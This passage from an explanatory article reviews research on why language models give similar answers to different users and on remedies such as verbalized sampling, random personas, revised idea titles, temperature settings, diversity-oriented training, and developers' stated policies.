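chance that it suits them × (1 − chance that they have already thought of it)

This gives 8% for A, 12% for B, 12% for C and 8% for D. These figures are too high, because people are more likely to think of what suits them. But the figures show why the most useful suggestion for someone who already has ideas may fall between the most common and the rarest.

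Alternatives matter most when users don't realize they have a choice. Someone who asks how to change careers and receives a plan for retraining may not consider doing the same job for a different kind of employer. An answer can also lose value when other people get it too. For example, the nine people who invented the Build-a-Breeze Castle could not all have built a business on it.

### Asking for something unusual

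The obvious remedy is to ask for a less typical answer. Parikh tried this with an earlier set of 44 models. They gave 12 different fruits when asked to "Name an unusual fruit", compared with four when asked for any fruit. But 78% of the answers were either durian (44%) or rambutan (34%), so durian seems to be the typical answer to this request.

The request still made answers more varied. With these shares, two randomly chosen answers match about 31% of the time, compared with about 70% for ordinary fruit in the full census. Users who make the request to avoid apple will succeed, but many of them will get durian.

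Jang, Kim and Lee found a similar pattern with numbers in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. When they asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls.

Longer answers leave more room for variation. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their request for a metaphor in five ways and tried each version on 12 topics with 15 models. One version asked the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Another asked it to consider which metaphor most language models would produce and then choose a different approach.

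All five reworded requests increased the variety of the answers' embeddings. With the two strongest, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labelling model could classify. However, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance, and the share of responses that the model could not classify rose from 20% to around 40%. Those responses might contain new ideas or just obscure ones. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the reworded requests produced better or worse metaphors.

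The experiment was partly a reply to Jiang and colleagues, who had concluded that developers need to address sameness during training. Their evidence was that one sampling method, min-p, did not make answers much more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that min-p has not been shown to affect variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods. A company can add prompts to its product with little effort, and users don't have to do anything.

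### Asking for several answers

Verbalized sampling, the method from the paper of that name, means asking a model for several answers and a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five coffee jokes with their probabilities. A program then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. The pick must be random for different users to get varied answers, because always taking the most probable joke would restore the default.

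The method relies on a gap between what a model can describe and what it does. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. It chose A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. They measured the error by total variation distance:

TV = ½ · Σ |p − q|

where p is the share an answer should have and q is the share it actually has. Choosing A every time gives ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.30, and a perfect match gives 0.

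Over five tasks of this kind, ordinary requests for one answer per call produced an average distance of 0.52. Asking the model to reason step by step reduced it only to 0.43, while asking for a list of examples or a set of probabilities reduced it to 0.03. But the prompts in these tasks stated the distribution, so the model could describe it by doing little more than repeating the instructions.

A test with opinion surveys is more convincing, because the model had to supply the percentages itself. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 survey questions as 100 people with different backgrounds, and the distance from the real results was 0.46. When they asked it directly for the percentages, the distance was 0.22. They found no clear difference in accuracy between asking directly and verbalized sampling. The model evidently had information about less common opinions that it rarely expressed,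 although its estimates still put more than a fifth of the probability on the wrong answers.

The probabilities may not be necessary if the aim is just to see more options. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions. The table shows how much of the range of answers each method covered when models could give up to 100 answers.

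| Request | Llama (8 billion parameters) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| All answers, with probabilities | 93.8% | 87.2% |
| Original verbalized sampling prompt | 89.3% | 77.6% |

Users may therefore get most of the benefit by asking for many answers. But the reply takes longer to read, and different users can still receive the same list. In the study of brand recommendations, for instance, every list of cordless drills contained the same five brands.

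### Giving each conversation a different starting point

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, trace the lack of variety to two causes and test a prompt for each. One cause is that models lack what the researchers call knowledge partitioning, the way knowledge is divided among people. A birdwatcher asked for a fitness product idea might think of a hiking app that follows migrating birds. A model has no such personal background and draws on everyone's knowledge at once, so its separate conversations tend to start in much the same place.

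Their remedy is to give each conversation a different persona. They tried famous fitness entrepreneurs, and also ordinary people, such as "a newbie software engineer", whom they chose at random from a large collection. They expected ordinary people to work better because their backgrounds vary more.

The other cause is fixation. Each idea stays in the conversation and influences the next, so a model that first suggests a progress-tracking device may then suggest several more. To counter this, Deng and colleagues asked the model to write short titles for all ten ideas, revise them to be bolder and more distinct from one another, and only then describe them in full.

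In the experiments, people and GPT-4o each produced ten fitness product ideas per session. Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o sort all the ideas by the area of fitness they address, the psychological need they meet and the form of the product, which allows 810 combinations. They prefer this to embeddings, which can make a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope look similar because their descriptions share features such as sensors and an app. The last column of the table shows roughly how many new categories each additional idea added within a session, so a lower number means more fixation.

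| | Combinations in 99 sessions | Combinations in 83 sessions | New categories per idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 208 | 196 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o | 89 | 85 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o with famous personas | 164 | – | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o with ordinary personas | 208 | – | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o with revised titles | – | 152 | 1.35 |
| GPT-4o with ordinary personas and revised titles | – | 240 | 1.07 |
| People with revised titles | – | 184 | 1.04 |

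Ordinary personas made GPT-4o's responses, taken as a group, as varied as people's, but they increased fixation within each session. The two prompts together produced 22% more combinations than people did.

The advantage over people comes with some qualifications. The sessions with revised titles produced all ten ideas at once, while the others produced them one at a time. When Deng and colleagues combined personas and revision but kept to one idea at a time, the improvement over personas alone was smaller. The instructions also differed, since people had to make each idea as different as possible from its own first version, not from their other ideas. The results therefore leave open whether people can benefit from the method. The study also did not measure whether the more varied ideas were good.

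Such prompts may be more useful with newer models. In groups of ten sessions, people's first ideas covered an average of 14.3 categories, GPT-4o's covered 8.7, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol's covered 4.2.

A persona chosen at random may produce ideas that don't suit the user. If users described their own circumstances instead, each conversation would start from a different point and the ideas would probably be more relevant. Deng and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest that companies write personas to match their different customers.

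### Changing the settings

Temperature is the setting that most directly controls randomness, but raising it does little for models that put nearly all the probability on one answer. Jang and colleagues calculate that in some of their tasks, GPT-4o would need a temperature of about 17 to choose between two options in a 70/30 ratio, but OpenAI allows a maximum of 2. Deng and colleagues report that a higher temperature did not close the gap with people.

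Turning off reasoning had a clearer effect in the census, where it made a typical answer about two-thirds as common among the other models. However, reasoning improves accuracy on many tasks, so turning it off may be harmless when a user wants the name of a cheese but may cause errors when they want help with a tax return.

### Training for variety

Developers can also train a model on the range of answers they want it to give. Skobelev and colleagues compare a model's variety with people's by calculating the chance that two answers to the same question match:

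C = Σ p²

R = C(model) ÷ C(people)

where p is the share of each answer. If people's choices divide 40/30/20/10, C is 0.30. A model that divides its choices 95/5 has a C of about 0.91, so R is about 3, which means that the model repeats itself three times as often as people do. A model that spreads its choices evenly over ten options has an R of 0.33, which is too much variety if the aim is to match people.

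Both problems occur in practice. When Skobelev and colleagues compared models' computer programs with programs that people had written for the same tasks, using similarity instead of exact matches, R ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning on the human programs moved it toward 1 from both directions. They also prove that

|C(people) − C(model)| ≤ √KL

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from people's and is 0 when they are identical. Fine-tuning on people's answers tends to reduce KL, so a model that learns those answers well enough cannot be much more repetitive than people.

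This seems to conflict with the finding that supervised fine-tuning caused the largest shift toward common answers in three series of open models. The training data probably explains the difference, since Skobelev and colleagues used answers from many people, while developers often use examples written by a few other models. The drawback of training on many people's answers is that developers have to collect a large number of them and decide whose to include. A model trained on the wedding plans of American couples would reproduce American habits.

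In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so if all its attempts at a problem use the same approach, training cannot reward a better one. *PRISM* (2026) addresses this with a control that draws out different kinds of answer, and reports that the control kept attempts varied during training on mathematics and programming. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) proposes a related method in which special markers specify which of several kinds of answer the model should give.

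This kind of control could let users ask for variety only when they want it. That would be useful because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns, too much variety produces random and unhelpful answers. But success in mathematics, where a program can check the answer, doesn't show that the method would produce good wedding plans.

### Thinking first and asking second

Users might also protect their own ideas by thinking of some before they consult a model, but experiments by Maier and colleagues suggest that this is not always enough. In one group, people wrote an idea of up to ten words on their own, and the model then rewrote it. The rewritten ideas still became more alike. In a sample of 20 conversations from this group, 90% of people accepted the model's version without developing it further.

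Only the people who used an ordinary chatbot could see its ideas before writing their own, and they were free to use it in other ways, so the experiment can't show whether asking the chatbot first is worse. Maier and colleagues cite earlier work by Qin and colleagues that did compare who proposes an idea first, and they say the timing of a model's help also matters.

The model's next step made a difference, though not always the one Maier and colleagues had predicted. They expected more varied ideas when the model asked questions or made suggestions than when it rewrote ideas or behaved as usual. The table shows the averages from their main experiment, with variety measured as each idea's distance from the average of the others in its group.

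| What the model did | Quality | Variety | Mental effort (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 60 |
| Made suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 58 |
| Rewrote the idea | 3.11 | 0.309 | 41 |
| Behaved as usual | 2.70 | 0.378 | 50 |
| No model | 2.68 | 0.343 | 57 |

Only one of the four predictions about variety held in this experiment, which was that questions would lead to more varied ideas than rewriting. In the second experiment, three of six held. Suggestions did much better there, and the usual chatbot again produced at least as much variety as questions did. Maier and colleagues think some of the usual chatbot's variety may have come from ideas that did not quite fit the task. Questions also took more effort than rewriting, which may put off someone who only wants a decent plan.

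Another approach is to make people stop before they accept a suggestion. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this with 129 students who received both sound and flawed suggestions for improving a research proposal. Students who had to justify each decision in writing accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for the other students. They accepted sound suggestions about as often as the other students did (86%, compared with 81%).

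The experiment did not measure variety, and its results may not carry over to defaults, because the flawed suggestions contained mistakes such as an invented theory or an irrelevant data source. A default such as a seated dinner at a wedding is not a mistake, and a couple could easily justify it without considering anything else. Asking people to name two alternatives before accepting a suggestion might work better, but Tao and colleagues did not test this.

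### Developers' stated policies

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, addresses part of the problem. It lists "fostering independent thinking over reliance on Claude" among the model's aims. It notes that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them toward its own views could have an outsized effect on society. It favours approaches that help people reason well over those that lead to dependence on AI or "a homogenization of views".

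The passage concerns views, so a model could be careful about politics and still suggest the same wedding to everyone. Elsewhere the constitution describes Claude's responses as more like policies than individual choices, and recommends imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message. The examples there are about harmful requests. If someone asks for a tree, the same exercise could support either always choosing an oak, as the best single answer for most people, or deliberately varying the tree. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution's ideals.

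OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for model behaviour. When OpenAI announced an earlier update, it said the document embraced "intellectual freedom", the idea that AI should help people explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions. That principle is mainly about which subjects a model will discuss, not how many different answers it offers.
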